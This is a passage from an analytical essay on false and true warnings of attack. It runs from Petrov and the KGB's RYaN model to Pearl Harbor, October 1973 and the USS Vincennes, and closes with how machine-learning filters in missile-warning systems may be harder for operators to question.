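Operators could compare a warning with their idea of what a real attack would look like. Petrov's five missiles did not match what he expected, and the changing numbers in June 1980 did not fit any pattern of attack. In November 1979, this comparison would have made the false warning seem real, because the data came from a simulation of the attack that officers had trained for. The 1995 rocket was ambiguous because a single missile would be a strange way to start a nuclear war, but an attacker might fire one to blind the radars before firing the rest.

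The clearest successes came when officers could compare the warning with data from the sensors. In 1979 this comparison exposed a false display that looked entirely convincing, and in June 1980 it let NORAD reject the first alarm within three minutes. Officers needed no unusual courage or insight to make it. But both errors arose in the computers and communications equipment, so the sensor data were still sound. In 1960 and 1983, the error was in what the sensor detected or how the computer interpreted it. In 1995, Russia's satellites offered a second source of data, but they would probably have shown nothing even if the rocket had been an attacking missile, because they watched missile fields in the United States.

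Khrushchev's visit to New York made an attack that day less likely. General political tension is harder to use as evidence. Relations were very bad in 1983, and many officers might have seen the alarm as the attack they feared, but Petrov judged a sudden first strike implausible. In 1995, the Cold War was over, and an attack from the direction of Norway would have had no obvious motive.

NORAD officers were expected to assess missile warnings, and a conference gave them a routine way to reject them. Soviet officers had less freedom to question warnings. The designers of their satellites were proud that computers, not people, made the assessment. But Petrov's centre was responsible for validating alarms, so he already had the authority he used, though he didn't use it in the way the rules intended.

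Allowing operators to doubt a warning is also of little use if others can act before anyone hears their doubts. On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command alerted its crews one minute before NORAD reported that the sensors had detected nothing.

Petrov thought it mattered who was on duty. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He believed any of them would have confirmed the alarm as a real attack.

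An incident in the mid-1970s counts against this. A technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one followed it and the rest recognised the mistake. Their officers were presumably professional soldiers too. But Petrov's colleagues would have faced a more frightening message than an alert order, with less time to ask anyone else.

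Podvig praises Petrov's courage in contradicting a computer that his superiors trusted. Courage explains why an officer might report doubts, but it does not show whether they are correct. In a real attack, a brave officer who trusted a mistaken intuition could do more harm than a timid one.

None of the six explanations clearly fits all five cases. Planners could most easily provide access to the original sensor data and training in the system's known weaknesses, since neither depends on having someone like Petrov on duty.

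### Why five good outcomes prove little

The known cases are not a fair sample of how people respond to false alarms, because one that led to a full nuclear exchange might have left no historians to record it. The absence of such a case is therefore weak evidence that the risk was low. A mistaken launch of one or two missiles might have left plenty of witnesses, so the absence of any such launch is some evidence that the officers and procedures were reliable.

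Five cases would be a small sample even without this problem. If people mishandled 45% of serious false alarms, there would still be about a 5% chance that all five ended well. Thousands of routine conferences also ended without harm, but most never came near a decision about nuclear weapons.

Secrecy and gaps in NORAD's early logs make the sample worse. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), an Institute for Defense Analyses study that covers the Thule alarm, was top secret when it appeared 15 years after the alarm. Petrov kept silent for ten years, partly because he thought the failure shameful for the Soviet army. Officials most want to hide embarrassing cases, so the public record may leave out alarms that people handled badly before someone else caught the mistake.

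Most accounts also come from the people who were right. Journalists have interviewed Petrov many times about why he doubted the computer, but there is no comparable interview with the officers at the one Soviet command centre that obeyed the mistaken alert order. Their reasons for believing the order could be more useful to a trainer. Hindsight also makes every reason for doubting a false alarm look sounder than it may have been.

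Petrov's main argument was that nobody starts a war with five missiles, but it would have failed against an unusual real attack, such as an unauthorised launch, a strike on the leadership, or the start of a larger attack. In the invented example from earlier, one alarm in a grave crisis meant a 91% chance of attack. Suppose half of all false alarms show five missiles or fewer, but only one real attack in 20 would begin that way. The low count then divides the odds of attack by ten, and the chance falls to about 50%, which was also Petrov's own estimate. If one real attack in four would begin with so few missiles, the chance is still 83%.

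Petrov could not have known that share, because it depended on American plans. An enemy who learned that Soviet officers dismissed warnings of small attacks could also have planned a small one. As evidence against an attack, Khrushchev's visit to New York has the same weakness. A government planning a surprise attack might send its leader abroad to make the victim feel safe, though few leaders would accept the risk of being in the target country.

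Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles was stronger as advice against launching at once than as proof that no missiles were coming. Even if the missiles had been real, five could not have destroyed the Soviet forces, so the leaders would have lost little by waiting unless the missiles were aimed at the people and communications needed to order retaliation.

The Soviet plan to wait for nuclear explosions gave the same protection, but Russia may now rely on it less. Since 2020, its published nuclear doctrine has allowed for a nuclear response to "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision added a massive launch of aircraft and other air or space weapons. Podvig thinks the basic procedures have probably stayed the same, because the reasons for them have not changed. If Russia did adopt launch on warning, its officers could make the same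 mistakes as Soviet officers did, and their superiors would have much less time to discover them.

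## The KGB's RYaN computer model and the Soviet war scare of 1983

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, ran a project to predict a nuclear attack days or even years ahead. It was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Such a forecast can stay in doubt much longer than a satellite warning of missiles, which proves true or false within about half an hour.

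RYaN combined a computer model, which scored Soviet strength against that of the United States, with an order for KGB stations worldwide to report signs that the West was planning a first strike. Historians know much more about the order than about the model.

### A score for Soviet strength

Nearly everything publicly known about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board interviewed more than 75 American and British officials but never saw the model's data. The US government released the review in part in 2015, with many of its sources blacked out.

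In the late 1970s, according to the board, the KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without a computer. The model went into service in 1979 and held 40,000 weighted data items, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

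The model fixed American power at 100. Its experts believed the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike with a score of 60, though they preferred 70. At 40 the position was critical, and below that the KGB and the military would tell political leaders they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The board gives no other score, so outsiders cannot tell how fast it fell.

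The report also refers to a predicted pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score dropping below 40. Censors removed the start of that passage, so readers cannot tell who made the prediction or how confident they were. The board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans.

A score of 45 measured Soviet power relative to that of the United States, not the probability of attack. It was a warning only if a much stronger United States would be tempted to strike, as KGB analysts assumed. Better data on the Soviet economy could not test that assumption. The United States had a far greater advantage in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons, and did not attack.

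### What the stations had to look for

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the KGB chief who became Soviet leader the following year, told a KGB conference that the new US administration was actively preparing for war. He gave a special KGB institute until November to draw up instructions for stations abroad. The advisory board reports that some officers thought the haste produced poor instructions.

In February 1983, KGB stations in London and other NATO capitals received a standing order to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. The KGB estimated that only seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the strike. All the preparations could therefore have taken place between two routine reports, and a station could then have warned Moscow in time only if an officer recognised them and sent an urgent telegram.

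The best evidence of what officers looked for comes from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, which worked on RYaN with the KGB. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* presents 233 pages of translated Stasi files, and the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Project RYaN* includes a KGB list of indicators from November 1984. The historian Simon Miles summarises the indicators in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020).

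| Kind of sign | Examples |
|---|---|
| Political and military | Unusually full car parks; officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls; extra maintenance of nuclear missiles |
| Intelligence | More Western agents entering Warsaw Pact countries; Western embassies destroying documents |
| Civil defence | Blood drives; checks on fallout shelters; museums closing to move their collections |
| Economic | Large transfers of assets to banks in neutral countries; mass slaughter of livestock |

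The advisory board's list adds the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings.

Many of these things might happen before a war, but they also happen for ordinary reasons. Suppose blood drives always took place before an attack, but also took place in half of all ordinary fortnights. If the odds of an attack were one in a million, a report of a blood drive would only raise them to two in a million.

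A long list makes this worse, and the final version had 292 indicators. If each had a 2% chance of appearing in any fortnight for innocent reasons, about six would appear every fortnight. Six signs would alarm anyone who did not know how many to expect in a quiet period.

### How the reports came to confirm the fear

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, is the main source on how stations responded. None of the London political officers who concentrated on RYaN believed that an attack was near, according to the advisory board, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The station sent alarming reports anyway because headquarters kept asking for them. Gordievsky later wrote that stations had to report alarming information even if they doubted it.

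KGB stations did not usually name their specific sources, which made their reports harder for Moscow to judge. In March 1984 the London chief had an officer cable Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base. The cable was sent as top priority and marked "of strategic importance". That same month a junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. If several stations had passed on the same news story, Moscow could have mistaken their reports for independent confirmation.

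KGB headquarters also rewarded reports that matched its list of warning signs. When the London station reported a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters singled out the report as especially interesting. To encourage the station, headquarters sent evidence of its own, including an assessment that a NATO paper on improving crisis communications was a significant sign of preparations for an attack.

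The advisory board describes this as a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which leaders' anxiety produced more reports and the reports increased their anxiety. It says even trivial items entered the database. If those items changed the score, it would have partly reflected what headquarters had asked for, even though it looked like a measurement.

However, no public evidence shows that a station's report ever changed the score, and a blood drive would probably have had little effect on a model built on budgets and labour supply. The two parts could have reinforced each other without sharing data, because a low score gave headquarters a reason to demand signs of attack, and each sign made the low score seem more urgent.

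The clearest examples of the cycle also date from early 1984, so they cannot explain what Soviet leaders feared in November 1983. And the London station often failed to send its fortnightly reports, so Moscow had to remind it.

### What leaders saw and believed

| Claim | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The KGB ordered stations to report signs of attack | KGB orders and Stasi files | Documented |
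| Officers sent reports they did not believe | Mainly Gordievsky's testimony | Credible, but from few witnesses |
| The Soviet score was 45 by 1984 | The advisory board, from secret sources | Reported, with no published printout |
| The Politburo received results every month | The advisory board, which says "reportedly" | Unconfirmed |
| Leaders believed the scores | Their background and their fears at the time | Inferred |

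The advisory board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. That is plausible, but engineers may also know enough to ask how a model could be wrong. The board concluded that the model's influence on the Politburo was unclear.

Miles doubts that RYaN produced much in 1983 that anyone could have believed. In his account, it was still a research project, and Warsaw Pact intelligence services argued about the indicators until 1986. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken".

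This seems to contradict the board's statement that the model had been running since 1979. The two accounts may describe different programs, one that scored national strength and another meant to process signs of an attack. The summary of Wolf's *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984) describes the KGB's system for detecting preparations for a first strike as new. If there were two programs, Miles has strong evidence that the detection system could not have given reliable warning in 1983, but much weaker evidence about the older scoring model.

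Some officials distrusted the project, though none of those described here had the authority to order a nuclear strike. Markus Wolf, the East German intelligence chief who wrote that note, later called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time". Stasi papers described by Unredacted (2014) suggest unease over a lack of "clear-headedness". In 1985 Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official in Moscow, pointed out that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and said Soviet systems deserved similar scepticism.

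Events after the score reached 45 are also evidence that Soviet leaders did not rely heavily on it. In late 1984 the Soviet Union agreed to resume arms talks, and by early 1985 the fear of a surprise attack was fading. Leaders who mainly followed the model should have become more afraid with the score so close to 40. The advisory board suggests that the fear faded partly because the expected attack had not come and two of the most suspicious leaders were gone.

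### The dispute over Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. That year they tested new message procedures and simulated moving through several levels of alert. The advisory board was told that some US aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Soviet planners had long expected a NATO attack to begin under cover of an exercise.

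Some Soviet forces clearly reacted. The board reports that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to air units, and that the air force suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November. In *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, Jones and Hoffman cite US intelligence records of nuclear-armed fighter-bombers on 24-hour alert in East Germany. According to these records, the alert included "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons".

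The board concluded that the Soviets were "genuinely worried", though it found it hard to gauge how worried they were and noted that US intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation. Nate Jones, who has published a collection of documents on Able Archer, goes further. He argues that the Soviet Union feared the exercise might be an actual attack, and he treats RYaN as a key source of that fear.

Miles argues that Soviet leaders did not fear that Able Archer 83 was cover for an attack. The Politburo dealt mainly with domestic matters at its meetings on 15 and 24 November. Mikhail Gorbachev, a Politburo member at the time, said the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention. An East German military report written before the exercise described the nuclear part of the script and said that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Miles also dates the end of the Warsaw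 Pact alert to 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use. Commanders who feared a hidden attack would have been unlikely to end the alert that day.

The most disputed evidence is a telegram that Gordievsky said he saw on 8 or 9 November. It reported an alert at US bases, and he took it to mean that Moscow feared the countdown to war had begun. Nobody has found a copy. The historian Mark Kramer, whose argument Miles endorses, thinks KGB agents passed on unfounded rumours about the exercise and Gordievsky misread them. Miles adds that KGB officials who served in Washington do not remember the telegram, but this is weak evidence against Gordievsky's account if, as the advisory board states, Moscow sent the telegram to stations in Western Europe.

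Many later accounts depend on Gordievsky. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a CIA monograph, also relies on his published testimony, though Miles credits the monograph with making that limitation clear. Gordievsky had a reason to make his information sound important, and former Soviet commanders had a reason to deny that they had panicked.

The National Security Archive (2018) says the Soviet documents it has published show that concern about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn. Leaders could worry about war without believing that this exercise was an attack, so the documents do not refute Miles. The evidence best fits a middle position, in which air commanders took serious precautions but the top leaders probably did not expect an attack that week. As with the US bomber crews in June 1980, preparing weapons does not prove that anyone believed the warning.

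The score does not easily explain the alert either. If it was still falling when it reached 45 in 1984, it was above 45 in November 1983, and so well above the critical level.

American officers had to interpret the Soviet alert without knowing any of this. Leonard Perroots, who headed intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in response. US intelligence agencies later judged that Soviet leaders saw no "genuine danger of imminent conflict". The advisory board thought this judgment was far too confident. It wanted analysts to state how likely each interpretation was and how dangerous it would be to wrongly reject it. By that standard, even a 10% chance that the Soviet fear was real could justify making an exercise look less like an attack.

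### Trusting a model for months

If the advisory board and Jones are right about RYaN, its main danger was that it raised leaders' estimate of the chance of an attack before any sensor gave an alarm. A model that wrongly convinced them an attack had become much more likely could lead them to believe a false alarm even if they reasoned correctly once it sounded. The satellite alarm that Petrov rejected came only six weeks before Able Archer. An experiment that tested only how leaders responded to an alarm would miss this earlier automation bias.

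On this reading, the KGB had years to check its forecast, but the extra time did not protect anyone because the agency spent much of it collecting evidence that could only support the forecast.

Leaders may also have already feared an attack and welcomed a model whose output matched that fear, much as players in Pogrebna and Paul's simulated crisis accepted AI output that matched their expectations. In that case, the model would still have made the fear harder to correct, but would not have started it.

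If Miles and Kramer are right, the slow pace helped. Intelligence officers had time to notice RYaN's faults, and its developers kept arguing about what it should measure. A watch officer who first sees a system's output during an attack warning doesn't have that time.

But the London officers' private doubts could help only if they reached the people making decisions. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, whereas under RYaN the London officers were mainly ordered to report signs of attack and could do so without saying what they thought the signs meant. If each fortnightly report had required the officer's own estimate of the chance of an attack, Moscow would have learned that the officers did not believe one was coming.

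## True warnings and correct displays that were disbelieved

Most of the false missile alarms described so far ended because officers doubted them. The same kind of doubt has led people to dismiss warnings of real attacks. No state has received a true warning of nuclear attack, so the evidence comes from conventional wars.

### A radar plot at Opana, December 1941

At 7:02 a.m. on 7 December 1941, two US Army privates at Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu in Hawaii, picked up a large group of aircraft on a mobile radar. One of them put the distance at 136 or 137 miles in the US Congress' *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr*. The planes were Japanese and reached Pearl Harbor less than an hour later.

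The privates almost did not report the reading. Their station had been running for about two weeks, mainly for practice, and its daily session ended at 7 a.m. Elliott's colleague, Joseph Lockard, at first saw no need to send the reading in, and seven or eight minutes passed before Elliott called. Nobody answered the direct line to the information centre, and on the other line a switchboard operator had to go and find an officer.

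The only officer there was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot. In the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, he said he heard at about 7:20 that the radar was following a large number of aircraft, and replied, "Well, don't worry about it." He had seen the plotting board used only once before and knew very little about his duties. On his way to work he had heard a radio station, which he took as a sign that B-17 bombers were flying in from the mainland. DocsTeach's *Radar Plot from Station Opana, Pearl Harbor, Hawaii* confirms that B-17s were due from San Francisco that day.

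Tyler believed the radar but misjudged whose planes it had found, which in missile warning would be an error of discrimination, not detection. He also told the commission that he had thought the planes were off course and might be "working out some problem". He had apparently noticed that the plot did not quite fit the bombers and found a harmless reason for it. The size of the group was his best clue. About a dozen B-17s were on their way, while the first Japanese wave had more than 180 aircraft, but he seems not to have asked how many planes the radar showed.

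The Army's inquiry held that Tyler took responsibility "by his assumption of authority", according to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report Who Was to Blame*. That seems harsh, because the Army had left an untrained man alone in the centre. A correct report would also have achieved less than people tend to assume, because it would have given about 35 minutes' notice and Tyler testified that nobody was standing ready that morning.

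The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the best-known explanation of the wider failure in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She argued that American officials had plenty of signals of a coming attack, but that these were mixed with far more noise, meaning reports that were irrelevant or pointed elsewhere, and stood out only in hindsight. The historian David Kahn later disputed this, arguing that US intelligence had held nothing that pointed to Pearl Harbor, which would mean the problem was in collecting intelligence rather than in sorting it.

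Neither argument fully explains Opana. Plots of other aircraft had been appearing around the islands for about an hour, which created some noise, and Tyler thought the board looked normal. But the radar station phoned him about the large group to the north, so it did not get lost among the other plots. He dismissed it because he already had an explanation.

### Israel's estimate in October 1973

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, made that kind of mistake central to *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). People interpret new evidence in light of what they already believe. Jervis thought this was often reasonable, because one odd report seldom justifies giving up a well-supported belief. They go wrong when they count a report as support for their own explanation even though it fits others equally well. Their confidence then grows with each such report, when it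 should stay the same.

Israeli military intelligence did something like this before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the Concept". It was based on good information about the earlier thinking of Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, but he had since changed his mind.

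When Egyptian troops massed along the Suez Canal, Israeli analysts put it down to an exercise. This explanation was reasonable at first, but became much less so when the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which an exercise would not explain. On the eve of the war, military intelligence still called an attack unlikely.

Signs of war had also appeared in the spring of 1973. Israel's chief of staff took costly precautions, while the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, judged an attack unlikely, and none came. Zeira's success gave others a reason to trust him in October, and the expense of the precautions gave them a reason to avoid a second mobilisation. This was probably partly a cry-wolf effect, but it is also sensible to trust an adviser who has just been right.

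The historian Uri Bar-Joseph argues that Israeli leaders were also misled by the absence of warnings from special listening devices in Egypt. The devices were meant to warn of war, but according to Bar-Joseph, Zeira let his superiors believe they were working when he had not had them switched on. If so, the leaders were reassured by devices that could not have reported anything, much like an officer reassured by a clear radar screen before the radar could have detected a missile.

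Early on 6 October, a trusted Egyptian source convinced the Israeli government that war would begin that day. Israel's defence plans assumed about 48 hours' notice to call up the reserves, but the country got less than twelve. A true warning may therefore do little good if people believe it too late.

### Sensors on the Gaza border, October 2023

Fifty years later, Israeli officers had something close to Hamas's written plan for the 7 October attack. The New York Times reported in late 2023 that they had obtained the document, about 40 pages long, more than a year before the attack. It described a barrage of rockets, drones to knock out the border's cameras and automated guns, and gunmen crossing into Israel on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. Officers judged that Hamas could not carry it out. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched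 the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

The document gave no date, and intelligence services collect many plans that nobody uses. The exercise was better evidence, because it suggested that Hamas was preparing to do what officers thought it could not do, and it should have weakened that belief. Soldiers who watched the border cameras also said afterwards that they had reported unusual activity and that their superiors had ignored them.

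Automation affected this failure differently from the others, because confidence in an upgraded barrier was one reason commanders felt able to keep few troops near the border. Israel had finished the barrier in 2021, with cameras, radar, underground sensors and remotely operated guns. Early on 7 October, Hamas drones destroyed cameras, communications equipment and some of the guns, and commanders lost much of their view of the border as gunmen crossed it. About 1,200 people died in the attack, and the attackers took about 250 hostages.

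Commanders relied on the barrier's sensors to detect any attack in time and made fewer other preparations, so this case differs from those in which someone disbelieved a warning. Their reliance was automation bias to the extent that the sensors' past performance did not justify it. It probably did not, because no enemy had previously tried to destroy so many sensors at once. The case also shows that many cameras failing together along a border are strong evidence of an attack, although a single broken camera is usually a fault.

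### What the screens showed on the USS Vincennes

The crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for a threat even though correct information was available on their own consoles. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

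In later accounts, the crew often overrules a computer that was right. Kahn and colleagues write in their 2024 study of automation bias that the ship's Aegis combat system identified the plane as civilian. In a 2026 article on West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues add that the crew rejected this output, and they cite the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry, published in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), does not support that version. Aegis tracked the plane accurately but did not identify it, which was a job for people. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking.

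| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported | What the correct reading could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily to 13,500 feet | Descending; 7,800 feet in the ship's later message | A climb made an attack less likely but did not rule one out |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Airliners use Mode III, but military aircraft can too |
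| Speed | 383 knots when the missile hit | 445 knots in the later message | Little, since an F-14 on patrol and an Airbus fly at similar speeds |
| Type of aircraft | No identification | F-14 | – |

The F-14 label came from a separate transponder reader, whose range the operator had to adjust by hand. Fogarty concluded that the operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and then left the range unchanged for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the device probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at the airport. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screens in front of the captain.

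The crew therefore began by trusting a machine's reading too much. They made an error of commission by attributing that reading to the airliner while the main system held the correct code.

The altitude error is harder to explain. The large screens could not show altitude, which appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles. Shortly before the captain fired, the sailor who coordinated tactical information called out that the plane was descending, although his own readout should have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain of what is happening misperceives data that conflict with it. Fogarty also considered the simpler possibility that the sailor called out the plane's range, which was falling, and his listeners took the numbers for altitude. People expecting an F-14 to dive at them would easily have made that mistake.

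The air-warfare officer beside Captain Will Rogers passed the report on without checking his own readout. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and heard about the plane mainly by voice, so he did not see a correct altitude and reject it.

Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the data from Aegis. General George Crist, the regional commander, said the report that the plane was descending may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it would have been decisive. Crowe had some grounds for doubt, because the plane was also approaching the ship, ignoring radio warnings and flying during a battle. But the false report may still have mattered, since Rogers had already held his fire once, when the plane came within 20 miles.

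The crew's experience was also misleading. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region had radioed challenges to 150 aircraft or vessels, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Those figures left out airliners that crews had recognised without a challenge. Ten airline flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that Sunday alone, whereas the inquiry lists eight F-14 patrols from there over roughly the preceding week. A nearby battle made a military flight more likely than usual, and Flight 655 was 27 minutes late, but the crew should still have considered an airliner a serious possibility.

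One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and told the captain, Rogers, that the plane was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, two men thought the plane was a regular pilgrimage flight. They recalled telling their ship's tactical officer, who did not remember hearing it.

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, an early press account, used leaks from the inquiry to blame the operators. Their errors were real, but the equipment made them more likely. Fogarty recommended finding a way to show altitude on the large screens and to make the transponder reader follow the selected aircraft automatically.

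The inquiry also shows why recorded data matter. Several crew members remembered the plane at about 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one man's figure to 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreck was falling towards the sea. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public that the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor. Fogarty found all three statements wrong.

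### How one expectation can be right and wrong

Jervis observed that people who turn out to be right have often been no more open-minded than those who turn out to be wrong. Petrov, who thought a surprise attack unlikely, dismissed a false alarm, while Tyler, who expected friendly bombers, dismissed a true one. Zeira held much the same view of Egypt in the spring of 1973, when it served Israel well, and in October, when it was disastrous.

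Suppose an officer using the invented sensor from earlier is sure that nobody will attack and dismisses every alarm. If the base rate is one attack in a million half-hour windows, about 1% of those dismissals will be wrong. If the base rate has risen to one in 1,000, about 91% will be wrong. The alarm and the officer's reasoning are the same in both cases, and the officer cannot tell from a long run of correct dismissals that the danger has grown.

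Reformers usually propose more warnings, more dissent or more pessimistic assumptions. Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), argued that such reforms cannot eliminate surprise, because each one has drawbacks. Officials who assume the worst will mobilise too often, and may provoke the enemy or stop believing their own alarms. If an organisation appoints someone to argue against every estimate, colleagues soon treat the objections as a ritual. Betts also thought that leaders who did not act on the intelligence they had caused the worst failures more often than the people who collected it.

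His argument should not excuse avoidable mistakes. Tyler could have asked how many planes there were, and the air-warfare officer on the Vincennes could have looked down at a readout. Those checks would have taken seconds and required no one to be more suspicious in general. But no such check could have shown Israeli analysts that Sadat had changed his mind.

Hindsight makes all four cases look easier than they were. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who were told how a historical conflict ended rated that ending as more predictable than others did, and most did not realise that knowing it had influenced them. Inquiries try to guard against this. In the US Congress' *Congressional Investigation Pearl Harbor Attack*, a general asked Lockard for what he actually remembered, "not colored by what has happened since". Few witnesses can do this, and Elliott could not say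 whether he had heard about the B-17s on the morning of the attack or only after publicity about an earlier inquiry.

Writers also choose these cases because disaster followed. Nobody holds an inquiry into an analyst who correctly ignores a worrying report, so we cannot estimate from these cases how often scepticism is a mistake.

### What disbelief would cost in a nuclear attack

A launch cannot stop warheads already in flight, so the main military harm from disbelieving a true warning would be the loss of weapons and of the means to give orders.

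Losing weapons to a surprise attack would matter less to the United States than it might seem, because its submarines could still retaliate. If an attack destroyed every silo and bomber, but five submarines were at sea, each with 20 missiles carrying four warheads apiece, the country could still retaliate with 400 warheads hours or days later. An attacker who understood this would gain little from surprise. This is the strongest argument for tolerating a missed warning, and it follows Betts's advice to prepare for surprise instead of counting on preventing it.

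The usual reply is that submarines are useful only if somebody can send them an order. In 1981 the political scientist John Steinbruner said the US command system's most serious weakness was its vulnerability. An attack on Washington and the main command centres might kill the president and the likely successors, or cut their links to the submarines. This vulnerability might also tempt an enemy to strike first if it believed the United States would wait.

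This danger is real, but a country can guard against it without launching on warning. The United States has airborne command posts that can send orders after ground centres are destroyed. British prime ministers leave sealed letters on their submarines with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. Both methods have risks. The letters, for example, leave a submarine's commander to decide whether the government has really been destroyed. But neither method requires a leader to trust a warning within minutes. A country with few weapons at sea and one vulnerable command centre is much less able to wait.

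Losing land-based missiles is a weaker reason to hurry when submarines survive. The loss would matter more if an enemy learned to find submarines, or if a government believed that only its silo missiles could strike certain targets in time.

A president can also wait without disbelieving the warning. Moving the vice president to safety, getting a command aircraft into the air or sending up bombers may be worth doing even when the chance of attack is only 1%.

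An officer who tells the president that an alarm with a 1% chance of being real is "false" would remove the reason for those steps. It would be better to report that an attack is very unlikely but not ruled out. The steps also carry some risk, because the other side may be watching for them, as the KGB was under RYaN.

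## Whether machine-learning assessments are harder to question than sensor displays

The air-warfare officer on the Vincennes could have discovered that a report was false by glancing at his own readout. That may not be enough to catch a false report from machine-learning software, which works out its own rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some governments may already use such software to watch for missiles, but they have said little about it.

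### What officials have said and what others infer

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping AI subordinate to humans. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has said that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst spots them, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. In these statements, neither commander named a warning system that uses machine learning.

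The US defence act for fiscal year 2025 says AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) covers weapons, the validation of orders and the execution of the president's decisions, but does not mention the warning that would lead to those decisions.

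Experts seem to disagree about what AI is already in use. Participants in a February 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop broadly agreed that AI was already part of early warning and signals processing. But Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. They may be using the term "AI" differently. The workshop report describes current US use as "classic AI", meaning programs with hand-written rules, and says only that the United States is probably exploring machine learning. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control.

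The best-documented candidate is a filter that the defence company Northrop Grumman developed for the US infrared warning satellites. Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that there are about 1,200 false alarms for every real launch, so an 80% cut would still leave about 240. The Space Force was due to start using the filter in 2025, but both press reports on it were published before then, so they cannot show whether it did. The Space Force has since described some of its new missile-warning software as "more automated", but automation need not involve machine learning.

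According to C4ISRNET, the filter examines features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude. When a track does not look like a real missile, the filter marks it as doubtful and leaves the decision to an operator. The operator may not catch the filter's mistakes, however. Suppose the filter wrongly marks one real missile in 1,000 as doubtful. On Reim's figures, an operator would then have to find that missile among roughly 960,000 false tracks. A new type of missile would be a greater danger, because the filter might mark every one as doubtful until engineers added the type to its training data.

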